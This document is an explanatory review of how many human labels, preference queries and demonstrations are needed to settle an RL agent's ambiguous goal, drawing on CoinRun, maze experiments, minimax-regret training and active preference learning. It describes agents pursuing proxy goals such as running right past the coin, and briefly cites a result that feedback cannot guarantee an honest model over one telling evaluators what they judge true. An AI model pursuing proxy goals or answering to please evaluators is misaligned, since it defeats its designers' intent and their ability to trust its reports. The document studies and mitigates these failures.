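# Counting the human labels and queries needed to settle an agent's goal

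## What makes a goal ambiguous, and what is being counted

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Its designers choose the reward to convey a goal they have in mind, the *intended goal*. Often the training situations are too similar to convey this goal fully, so the agent would have earned the same reward by pursuing any of several goals. A goal that still fits all the data the agent has received is a *candidate goal*. When more than one remains, further human input is needed to settle which one the designers meant.

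Researchers can measure human input by counting judgements on examples, answers to questions, and demonstrations. They can therefore compare methods by how much input each one needs, as well as by how well the agent performs in the end. There are three broad approaches. In *passive supervision*, people judge examples chosen at random or from a fixed list. In *active querying*, the learner chooses what to ask. In the third approach, the learner studies unlabelled observations, works out for itself what the candidate goals might be, and consults a person late or never.

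### The coin at the end of the level

The usual example of an ambiguous goal comes from CoinRun, a video game in Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past monsters and other hazards, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always sat at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. Then they moved the coin to a random spot within reach. The agents still avoided hazards competently, but they mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right was a *proxy goal*, which earned the same reward as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. The *International AI Safety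 Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin example.

A raw score can hide this failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, which sounds like a partial success. But a crude baseline that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. Most of the coins simply lay in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining 3.63 points plausibly come from the trained agent's skill at dodging monsters and lava, and they show it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. (Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would bump into an invisible coin, so the scores in the two papers do not line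 up.)

### When two goals are really different

Armstrong and colleagues also give a compact definition of what went wrong. Let R be the intended reward and R′ some other reward. Let E be the set of training levels and E′ the set of test levels. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and π(R) is a policy that earns as much R as possible. An agent with policy π undergoes *goal misgeneralisation* if there is an R′ such that:

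- on E, π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R);
- on E′, π ≈ π(R′), while π(R′) and π(R) differ.

The optimal policies for R and R′ agree on the training levels but differ on the test levels, and the agent follows R′. In CoinRun, R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end of the level.

Other definitions of goal misgeneralisation differ slightly. Langosco and colleagues ask whether the agent's path at test looks more like the pursuit of some reward than like the running of an arbitrary policy, and count it as misgeneralisation if it does and the intended reward is low. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, drop the restriction to reinforcement learning and require that the system still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot. It got stuck when they turned its view of the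 world upside down, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully and accumulated negative reward. The feedback had been correct throughout and had never rewarded following itself, but it did not settle which goal the agent would learn.

The evidence is against relying on an agent to resolve an ambiguous goal the way its designers would. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Leaving aside mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time, choosing by colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek objects in mazes and recorded their choices between 276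 pairs of objects. Shape tended to influence these agents' choices more than colour. The two set-ups differ in objects and training, so the results do not contradict each other, but in both of them the choice came from the training history and the biases of the network, neither of which carries any information about whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things.

Some ambiguity is harmless, though, and should not be counted. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity that arise when inferring a reward from observed behaviour. The harmless kind is representational unidentifiability. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states and rewards of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) produce the same behaviour in every possible environment, because adding a constant or changing the units alters no decision. No experiment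 can remove this ambiguity. The kind that matters is experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards both explain the behaviour in the environments observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can choose the environments freely can eliminate it with a logarithmic number of them.

Two rewards are then distinct candidate goals only if they lead to different behaviour or different labels in some situation, which is called a *disambiguating example*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a matching notion for game levels, in which a level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a set margin. A CoinRun level with the coin halfway along the only path is not distinguishing,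 because an agent that runs right will collect the coin anyway. The *disambiguating share*, written m below, is the fraction of a dataset or set of levels that consists of disambiguating examples.

### The units

A *label* is one human judgement or one reward signal attached to one example. For instance, a person might judge whether a screenshot shows success. A *reward-labelled episode* is a whole play-through with its reward. In CoinRun, the game's code issues the reward, so an extra episode takes no human time. Where no such code exists, a person has to watch the episode and judge it.

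In a *preference query*, a person sees two behaviours and says which is better. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, treat it as the low-effort way for people to give input in robotics. In their leading example, a user shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee, keeping it well away from the laptop but paying little attention to how close it passes to a person. The demonstrations therefore give the robot a good deal of evidence about laptops but almost no reliable evidence about people. Asking for more demonstrations would mean relying on a user who had already struggled to give them. The robot instead presents two trajectories that differ in distance to the person, and the user picks one.

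A *demonstration* is a full example of the desired behaviour, performed by a human. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes it from a correction, in which the person improves a flawed attempt instead of starting from nothing. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that demonstrating takes work, because the person has to imagine the behaviour before showing it. A demonstration can carry far more information than a yes or no, but how much it carries about the goal depends on where it takes place. One demonstration on a level with the coin left of the agent's usual path can separate "get the coin" from "go right", which even a thousand demonstrations on the original training levels cannot do.

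An agent makes *help requests* while it is already at work. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent hand individual decisions to an expert, which was a second trained agent standing in for a human supervisor. They measure the proportion of timesteps on which the agent asks for help. They assign no penalty to a request because, they argue, how much asking for help matters relative to harmful behaviour varies too much between applications. Even a low rate can mean many requests. An agent that asks on 5% of timesteps makes 50 requests in an episode that runs to CoinRun's limit of 1,000 timesteps.

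*Unlabelled experience* consists of observations from the new setting with no reward or judgement attached. For example, Armstrong and colleagues' ACE agent gathers images from the altered levels before it asks a person a single question.

These units can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. A perfect yes/no answer conveys at most one bit, while a demonstration may convey many, and a person may spend a second on the answer and ten minutes on the demonstration. Methods also commonly combine different kinds of supervision. In Merker and colleagues' experiments, for example, the simulated robot receives ten demonstrations before it asks its first question. A method's *supervision budget* is everything it takes from people, including whatever its developers used to tune it.

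### How many answers, at the least

Suppose k candidate goals remain and a person answers yes/no questions without error. After n answers, the learner could have heard at most 2ⁿ different sequences. If 2ⁿ is smaller than k, at least two candidates would have produced the same sequence, and the learner cannot tell them apart. So in the worst case it needs at least log₂ k answers, which is one for two candidates, three for eight, and ten for a thousand. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) states this bound for any finite set of hypotheses and analyses a strategy for approaching it, which is to always ask the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly.

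The bound is a minimum, and a problem can require many more questions. Nowak points out that a question splitting the candidates in half may not exist. If every available question singles out one candidate ("is it the coin?", "is it the wall?"), the worst case takes k − 1 questions, or 999 for a thousand candidates. Wrong answers raise the number further. CoinRun has more than two candidates. Langosco and colleagues note that their agent might have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall, and they ran further experiments before settling on "move right".

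For passive supervision the number that matters is m. If each random example is disambiguating with probability m, then n of them all fail to be so with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, that expression has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m), rounded up.

| Disambiguating share m | Random labels for a 95% chance of meeting one | Well-chosen queries |
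|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 29 | 1 |
| 2% | 149 | 1 |
| 1% | 299 | 1 |

For small m, the number of labels needed is close to 3/m, so halving m doubles the labels. It is therefore important to count only examples that separate the goals. If a designer moves the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels, m is less than 2%, because the crude baseline of Armstrong and colleagues collected the coin on more than half of such levels by running right. The effective share may be closer to 1%, and the number of labels needed closer to 300 than 150.

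The right-hand column is also only arithmetic, and it assumes a lot about the learner. To ask one well-chosen question, a learner must already know what the candidate goals are, or at least be able to recognise a disambiguating example before anyone has labelled it. It also needs access to such an example, which an agent that has only ever seen coins at the right-hand end of a level does not have.

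The middle column is also optimistic because an agent can meet a disambiguating example without learning from it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for agents trained to maximise average reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at any policy within ε of the best. If the disambiguating share is no larger than ε, at least one policy that training would accept pursues the proxy goal, because failing on so few levels lowers its average reward by at most ε. Langosco and colleagues did find less misgeneralisation when they mixed randomly placed coins into training, but how large a share an agent needs has to be determined by experiment.

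At m = 0 the formula gives no answer, and for some goals m may always be 0. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compares a system that reports its beliefs honestly with one that gives whatever answers human evaluators would judge to be true. The two can behave alike wherever the evaluators judge correctly. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if the feedback during training is perfect, so more labels of the same kind do not help in that case.

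### Reading the curve

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of human input used so far. Methods can be compared by their performance on a fixed input budget, or by their *queries to threshold*, the amount of input each needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *Targeting Optimal Active Learning via Example Quality* (2014) calls these fixed-label and fixed-loss comparisons.

With two candidate goals and perfect answers, the calculation above gives random labelling a 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ chance of having settled the goal after n labels. At m = 2%, that is 18% after 10 labels and 64% after 50. A well-chosen query settles the goal with the first answer. After 500 labels, random labelling is also above 99.9%, so a comparison at that point would show almost no difference between the methods, even though one needed only a single answer. The count is therefore worth treating as a score,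 because final performance alone cannot distinguish these methods, and the difference may determine whether a method is practical when a person has to supply each answer.

Published studies more often compare performance at a fixed budget than the budget needed for a fixed performance. Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag (2026), in *The Speed-up Factor*, reviewed 306 papers from 2017 to 2024 that tested ways of choosing examples to label. Of these, 271 plotted a learning curve, 169 compared final performance at a fixed budget, and only 26 compared the budget needed for a fixed performance. Results at a fixed budget depend heavily on the budget chosen, since the methods converge as labels accumulate. They are also not directly comparable across studies because, as *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) points out, each study expresses its gain in its own metric. For example, Merker and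 colleagues report an advantage of up to 30.8% over standard active preference learning when the robot may ask only a few questions. This is good evidence that the choice of question matters most when questions are scarce, but we can't tell from the percentage alone how many questions the robot saved.

Trinh and colleagues suggest summarising the whole curve by the area under it, but Kath and colleagues criticise this measure because it changes with the number of rounds an experimenter includes. Their alternative, the speed-up factor, is the number of labels a method needs divided by the number random sampling needs for the same performance. If the method needs 150 labels and random sampling needs 600, the factor is 0.25. The speed-up factor assumes that this ratio stays roughly the same at every level of performance, which may be reasonable for ordinary classification, where each label adds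 a little. That assumption fails for the two-goal problem. At m = 2%, random labelling takes 35 labels for an even chance of settling the goal, 149 for a 95% chance and 228 for 99%, while the chosen query takes one label at every level. The saving grows more than sixfold between an even chance and 99%, so the number of queries needed to reach a threshold means little unless the threshold is stated. In CoinRun the threshold also has to be well above 55.50%, because a policy that ignores the coin already scores that.

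## Passive supervision with disambiguating examples in the training data

The simplest way to settle an ambiguous goal is to train on situations in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. The agent does not have to recognise these situations or ask anyone about them. It trains with the same algorithm and reward as before, but on a broader mixture of levels in which pursuing the wrong goal earns less reward. Where a program computes the reward, as in CoinRun, a developer can get thousands of extra labels for almost nothing and has little reason to build a system that needs fewer.

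### Moving the coin in a few levels

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed in how often the coin was placed at random during training. They counted a capability failure if an agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralisation if it missed the coin and reached the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and higher shares reduced it further.

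The agents trained on 100,000 levels unless otherwise stated, so 2% is about 2,000 levels. The coin would have been in the agent's way in perhaps half of those, which leaves about 1,000 disambiguating levels. The agents also played each level many times. Training ran for 200 million timesteps, with at most 1,000 per episode, so each agent played at least 200,000 episodes. If it visited all levels equally often, at least 4,000 of those episodes had a moved coin. The developers produced the moved-coin levels with one change to the level generator.

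Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that 2% was the smallest share above zero tested in the CoinRun experiment, so a lower one might have worked as well, and 2% is not necessarily a threshold. It also didn't remove the problem completely, since more randomisation helped.

### How far the coin has to move

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment but varied how far from the end of the level the coin was placed. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins placed anywhere. As a control, they made the coin invisible to an agent trained with it fixed at the end. Its score barely changed, so it had probably collected moved coins only by running into them by chance.

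This result concerns the range of coin positions and gives little evidence about how few labels would be enough. Shah and colleagues placed coins in steps of 10% of the level's length, so a coin in the last 20% could be 80, 90 or 100% of the way along, and was short of the far end in about two levels out of three. They also used almost 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues.

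In a second Procgen game, Maze, varying the goal's location slightly during training was not enough to stop the agent from relying on location. A mouse has to find a piece of cheese, and if the cheese is always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse learns to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged the region in steps from size 1 to 16. The mouse got better at finding cheese in fully randomised mazes as the region grew, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Even a region of a few squares puts the cheese outside the exact corner in most mazes, so many training examples did not quite fit "go to the corner".

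Those examples were weak, though, because a mouse that heads for the corner ends up near the cheese and needs only a short detour to reach it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own maze. They mixed in levels with the cheese confined to a square region around the corner, and agents trained by ordinary sampling scored poorly on unrestricted levels regardless of the region's size.

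It isn't clear why a narrow spread worked in CoinRun and failed in Maze. The games differ, and so did the agents. The one Shah and colleagues trained had a memory, used a different learning algorithm, and trained on far more levels. Still, the contrast is a reason not to describe a training set by its disambiguating share alone, because the share measures how often the goals conflict but not how much reward an agent loses by pursuing the proxy goal when they do.

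### Letting an adversary pick the levels

If disambiguating levels are rare, training can be arranged to use them more often. This is the idea behind minimax-regret training, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation. The *regret* of a policy π on a level θ is the reward it misses there:

regret(π, θ) = (best achievable return on θ) − (return of π on θ).

Standard training maximises average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax-regret training instead trains the agent to minimise its maximum regret across all levels, using an adversary, a program that selects the levels on which the agent's regret is highest.

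An agent that pursues the proxy goal loses little reward on average when disambiguating levels are rare. But it can get no reward on a disambiguating level, and an adversary that finds such a level will keep choosing it until the agent learns the intended goal.

If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every level, so its average regret is also at most ε on any mixture of those levels, including one made up entirely of disambiguating levels. This bound does not depend on the disambiguating share m, whereas under average-reward training the proxy goal can survive whenever m is no larger than ε.

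The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can select, and it weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst level. It can also weaken if the agent sees only part of its surroundings, because two levels may then look identical but require different actions, and no policy can avoid regret on both.

Regret matters here because low reward alone would be a poor basis for selecting levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried adversaries that selected the levels with the lowest return. In a maze, about 18% of ordinary levels were unsolvable because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Under most training mixtures, around 80% of the levels these adversaries stored were unsolvable, and the agents did not learn to handle even ordinary levels. An unsolvable level has zero regret because no policy could do better, so a regret-maximising adversary discards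 it.

In practice the adversary works from a stored collection of 4,096 levels, and training repeats the following steps:

1. Generate new levels from the ordinary training mixture, in which a fraction m is disambiguating.
2. Let the current agent play them without learning, and estimate its regret on each.
3. Keep the levels with the highest estimated regret.
4. Draw levels from the collection, train the agent on them, and update the estimates.

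This is robust prioritised level replay, or PLR. A second method, ACCEL, also copies the levels the agent has just trained on, makes a dozen small random edits to each copy, and keeps the copies on which the agent also does badly. In the main experiments, the edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse, but could not turn an ordinary level into a disambiguating one. ACCEL therefore still relied on the generator for the rare disambiguating levels, but it could make more of them by editing, whereas PLR could only replay them.

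Both methods require a value for the best achievable return on a level. A generally applicable estimate is the highest return any version of the agent has obtained there. As an idealised alternative, Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote a solver for each game that computes the exact maximum, for instance from the shortest path to the cheese.

### How small a share is enough

They compared these methods with uniform sampling from the training mixture in three small maze games. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese usually sits in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, it usually sits on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests. Disambiguating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collects keys for their own sake wastes time. The share of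 disambiguating levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines.

| Game | Uniform sampling | Adversary, estimated maximum | ACCEL, exact maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | below 1% for most methods | 0.001% |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | ACCEL does worse than uniform sampling | 0.001% |

The entries are the approximate shares of disambiguating examples in the training data at which agents generalised correctly, judged by average return on disambiguating levels. With some adversaries in the first game, agents also generalised correctly at shares below 1%. The smallest non-zero share tested was 0.001%.

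A run of 200 million steps with uniform sampling, at 128 steps per level, uses about 1.6 million generated levels. About 156,000 of them are disambiguating if the share is 10%, and about 16 if it is 0.001%. With the settings Abdel Sadek and colleagues list, ACCEL draws roughly as many new levels from the generator as uniform sampling does. So in the first two games, ACCEL with the exact maximum learned the intended goal from around 16 generated disambiguating levels and the edited copies it made of them.

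That is the most favourable result for passive supervision in these experiments, and it depends on the solver. For Keys and Chests, the solver compares 21,600 possible orders of collection per level. A program that computes the best possible return on every level already contains a full description of the intended goal and how to achieve it, and developers of a complicated system will rarely have such a program.

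Without the solver, estimated regret was too low on Keys and Chests levels with many keys and few chests. An agent seldom achieves a high return on these levels by luck, so the best return recorded for them is too low. The adversary therefore passes over exactly the levels it should select. ACCEL gives the adversary more freedom than PLR does, which did harm here because it led the adversary further astray.

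In Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one agent from each configuration and tested it on 122 versions of the same maze, with the cheese in a different square each time. Agents trained with better methods or a higher share of disambiguating examples reliably fetched the cheese from more squares, but even some successful agents did not do so from every square. An agent can therefore have a good average return and still fail when the cheese is in certain squares.

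The thresholds also depend on what the agent finds easy to learn. In Cheese on a Dish, the experimenters encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's once, to bias the agent towards the dish. When they encoded the dish's position once, uniform sampling became fairly robust even with a small share of disambiguating examples. More copies made uniform sampling perform considerably worse but had little effect on the adversarial methods. There is no reason to expect the 2% from CoinRun, or the 10% from the maze games, to carry over to another task.

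Longer training helped somewhat. At a share of 0.1% in the same game, agents trained with uniform sampling gradually stopped misgeneralising as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. Below that share, even 1.5 billion steps of uniform sampling did not match what most adversarial methods achieved in 200 million.

### Knowing what to vary

The main objection to broader training data is that somebody must know which features to vary. CoinRun's levels varied a great deal in layout and hazards, but this did not help because the coin's position stayed fixed. Langosco and colleagues knew to randomise that position because they had fixed it themselves. In their experiment with yellow lines and gems, the yellow line appeared at random places in the maze throughout training, which ruled out location as a proxy but left colour and shape confounded.

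Shah and colleagues say a core difficulty is anticipating all the relevant kinds of diversity, and they point to image classification, where people have often missed some. One skin-lesion classifier was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, and a pneumonia classifier was more likely to diagnose pneumonia in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients.

Their experiment gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to request. It also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. Given one with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it output the question "What's 6?" before answering. The missing example, an expression with no unknowns, takes seconds to write, so nearly all the effort lies in foreseeing that it is needed.

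One good reply to this objection is that designers need to know which feature carries the intended goal, which is easier than guessing every proxy. Langosco and colleagues found two proxies inside a single CoinRun agent. The part that chooses actions had learned to move right, and when they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. The part that predicts reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. Designers can move the coin without discovering either proxy, and moving it counts against both.

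Variety in the training data can also be enough to disambiguate the goal, even if nobody designed it to rule out a particular proxy. In the game Monster Gridworld, the agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present, and it kept hoarding shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200. The longer training episodes included the disambiguating situations, in which the monsters were gone.

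Waiting for such situations to arise can be harmful, however. In another of their games, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are standing, and it learns continuously in a world that never resets. While the agent is still unskilled, it would improve in the same way whether its goal was to chop as fast as possible or to chop sustainably. It gets experience that distinguishes the two goals only once it can cut down nearly all the trees. The agent eventually learned to chop sustainably, after a long period of almost no reward. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never grew back.

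An adversary with a wide choice of levels further reduces the demand on designers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume no prior knowledge of the proxy goal or of which levels are disambiguating. In one variant, they let ACCEL's edits move the cheese anywhere, and ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even when the original training mixture contained no disambiguating levels. The designers no longer need to decide how often the cheese should move or notice that its position matters, but they still need a generator in which it can move. In Keys and Chests, the corresponding edit switched between many keys with few chests and the reverse, which is the distinction the experimenters had built the game around. Designers have to supply such knowledge, whether or not it counts as part of the supervision budget.

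The adversary also needs a reward that stays correct on unusual levels. CoinRun's code rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it is. If developers had rewarded reaching the end of the level, moving the coin would not have affected the reward, and an adversary would have trained the agent to run right even more reliably. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may well be wrong in such rare cases and leave the problem to future work.

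The whole approach is practical because the reward is automatic. PLR and ACCEL reduce the share of disambiguating levels that the generator has to supply, but they need more reward signals in total, because the agent also plays some levels only to let the adversary estimate the agent's regret. Under the listed settings, both methods run about three rounds of play for each round that trains the agent, which raises the total from about 1.6 million scored plays to about 4.7 million in a run of 200 million training steps. Computing time only doubled in the first two games, from 40 minutes to 80. If a person had to judge each play and took ten seconds, even the 1.6 million plays of uniform sampling would take more than 4,300 hours.

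## Active querying where the candidate goals differ

A person who labels randomly chosen examples mostly labels situations where every candidate goal predicts the same answer. If the disambiguating share is 2%, 49 labels in 50 carry no information about which goal the designers meant, however carefully the person judges them. Active querying is meant to avoid these uninformative labels. A learner that can list its candidate goals can also compute what each one predicts, so it can tell before asking whether an answer would count against any of them. For example, if "get the coin" and "go right" both predict that a person will prefer the first of two CoinRun play-throughs, there is no reason to ask anyone to compare them.

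### What an answer is worth

To learn from preference queries, the learner needs a model of how the person's choice depends on the goal. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, state for rewards that are weighted sums. Let φ(A) be a list of numbers describing trajectory A, for instance how many coins the agent collected and how far right it got. Let w be the weights that a goal puts on these features, so that the reward of A is w·φ(A). Then

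P(person prefers A to B) = σ(w·φ(A) − w·φ(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Under this model, the person picks each of two equally good trajectories half the time. If one trajectory's reward is higher by 1, they pick it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2.2, they pick it 90% of the time.

"Go right" is then a weight vector with all its weight on distance, and "get the coin" is one with all its weight on coins. The learner starts with a prior, P(w), which says how plausible each weight vector is before any answers arrive. It multiplies this by the probability that w gives to each answer it receives:

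P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × … × P(answer n | w),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The result is the posterior. Goals that made the actual answers likely gain probability, and the others lose it.

To choose the next query, the learner can calculate how much each possible query would tell it about the goal. This is the information gain:

I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | goal)].

H is entropy, measured in bits. For a two-way choice in which one answer has probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when both answers are equally likely. H(answer) is the learner's current uncertainty about what the person will say. E[H(answer | goal)] is the average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the goal. The following calculation assumes two equally likely goals.

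| Query | H(answer) | E[H(answer given goal)] | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both goals favour A, answers always right | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| One goal favours A, the other B, answers always right | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| One goal favours A, the other B, answers right 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| A and B equally good under both goals | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

When A and B are equally good under each goal, the query is useless because the person would choose at random whichever goal was right. Its answer is still unpredictable, so a learner that asked the question whose answer it was least sure of could easily choose this query.

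An answer that is right 90% of the time moves the learner from even odds to 90% confidence in one goal. A second such query then provides only 0.21 bits on average, because the learner can already guess the answer fairly well. If the second answer agrees with the first and the errors are independent, confidence rises to 98.8%. If answers are perfect but only 2% of queries distinguish the goals, a query drawn at random provides an average of 0.02 bits to a learner at even odds.

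Real rewards have continuous weights, so there are more than two candidates to compare. The learner draws a sample of M weight vectors from the posterior and scores each possible query by

I ≈ (1/M) Σ P(q | w) log₂[P(q | w) / P̄(q)],

where the sum runs over the sampled weight vectors w and both answers q, and P̄(q) is the average probability of answer q across the sample. The score is high when the individual weight vectors make confident predictions that split about evenly between the two answers. The learner asks the highest-scoring query, updates the posterior, and repeats.

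Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper is a standard reference for learning a reward from comparisons in reinforcement learning. A person compares trajectories, and the agent trains on the reward inferred from the answers. Others have since applied the idea to fine-tuning language models.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out, however, that a reinforcement learner can't ask about arbitrary trajectories, because it has to reach them first. Their algorithm fits a reward to the answers so far, then draws another reward at random from around it, with more spread in directions where the answers have provided little evidence. It trains a policy for the drawn reward and asks the person to compare one of that policy's trajectories with one from the previous policy, so each question compares behavior under two plausible goals. A second version collects a batch of trajectory pairs and selects the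 most informative ones, so that several people can answer at once.

In CoinRun, active querying would help only on levels where the coin is off the agent's usual path, because the policies for the two goals behave much the same on the original training levels.

### Finding out what the demonstrations left open

Selecting queries by information gain also depends on the starting posterior. If that posterior puts high probability on the wrong goal, queries that could correct the error will have low expected information gain, so the learner will ask about something else.

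This can easily happen when a robot learns from demonstrations first. In Merker and colleagues' coffee example, the mug passes the person at a different distance in each demonstration. Standard methods assume the user attends to every feature equally, so they treat the inconsistency as evidence that distance to the person doesn't matter. But the user may have been concentrating on the laptop.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model the probability of demonstrating a trajectory τ as proportional to exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(τ)), where wᵢ is the importance of feature i to the user and βᵢ is how consistently the user attends to it in the demonstrations. If βᵢ is close to zero, wᵢ has almost no effect on how likely the demonstrations are. No analysis of the same demonstrations can then distinguish a feature the user doesn't care about from one the user neglected.

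The robot can at least detect which features are in this position, since features that a demonstrator optimises vary little between demonstrations and neglected ones vary a lot. How much counts as "a lot" depends on the feature. So before any demonstrations, the developers simulate policies with many different rewards and record how much each feature varies when the reward includes it and when it doesn't. Given real demonstrations, the robot computes the variance σᵢ² of each feature and looks for the set U of neglected features that best explains all the variances together:

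P(U | variances) ∝ P(U) × Π P(σᵢ² | whether i is in U).

Irrelevant features vary a lot too, and asking about them would waste the user's time. A language model therefore judges which features matter for the task. In the follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 ten times per feature whether a typical person would consider it necessary, and took the majority answer.

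Together, the two steps sort the features into three groups: well taught, underspecified (relevant but neglected) and irrelevant. In the earlier paper, the robot named the underspecified features and requested new demonstrations that took account of them. This recovered the reward significantly better than random querying or passive data collection. In the follow-up, the robot uses preference queries instead and chooses them based on how the features were sorted.

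It does this by rebuilding the prior. The robot first summarises what it learned from the demonstrations as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a precision for each weight. The precision is high when there is little uncertainty about the weight. The robot then edits each group separately.

| Feature group | Mean of the weight | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | as learned from the demonstrations | as learned from the demonstrations |
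| Underspecified | 0 | 0, so all values are equally plausible |
| Irrelevant | 0 | typical of the well-taught features, scaled by the language model's share of "irrelevant" verdicts |

After this edit, nearly all the uncertainty is about the underspecified features. Ordinary information gain is then higher for pairs of trajectories that differ on exactly those features, so the selection rule does not need to change.

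The robot can also tell the user which features it is unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and ask the user to focus on them when comparing the two trajectories. It then assumes that the answer depends only on those features.

### How much the rebuilt prior saved

Merker and colleagues tested this in two simulated scenes where a robot arm carries an object over a cluttered surface. One is the coffee scene. In the other, the arm carries a utensil near a stove and a person. Each scene has four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. The simulated user gave ten demonstrations while neglecting one or two of the relevant features, so each scene has ten possible combinations of neglected features. They scored the robot by the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest, scaled by the range of rewards in the test set.

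Averaged over all 20 combinations, the rebuilt prior outperformed standard active preference learning by 13.0% after five queries and by 11.3% after ten. The 30.8% in the paper's abstract is the largest gap in any single combination, which occurred after four queries in the stove scene, when the user had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The averages are a better estimate of how the method would perform on a new task.

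Correcting only the irrelevant features helped, but less than the full edit. Another variant kept the original posterior and selected queries for what they would reveal about the underspecified features. It also recovered the reward more slowly than the rebuilt prior, so asking about the right features was not enough while the misleading evidence from the demonstrations remained.

When the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discarded good evidence, started from a lower score, and recovered only as answers came in. With a single neglected feature, performance peaked after a few explained queries and then declined. The method limits the total size of the weights, so as the robot grew more certain that the neglected feature mattered, the weights on the other features shrank. The robot could not learn how to balance that feature against the rest from answers about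 that feature alone. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the user's attention as the gaps close, but they have not tested this.

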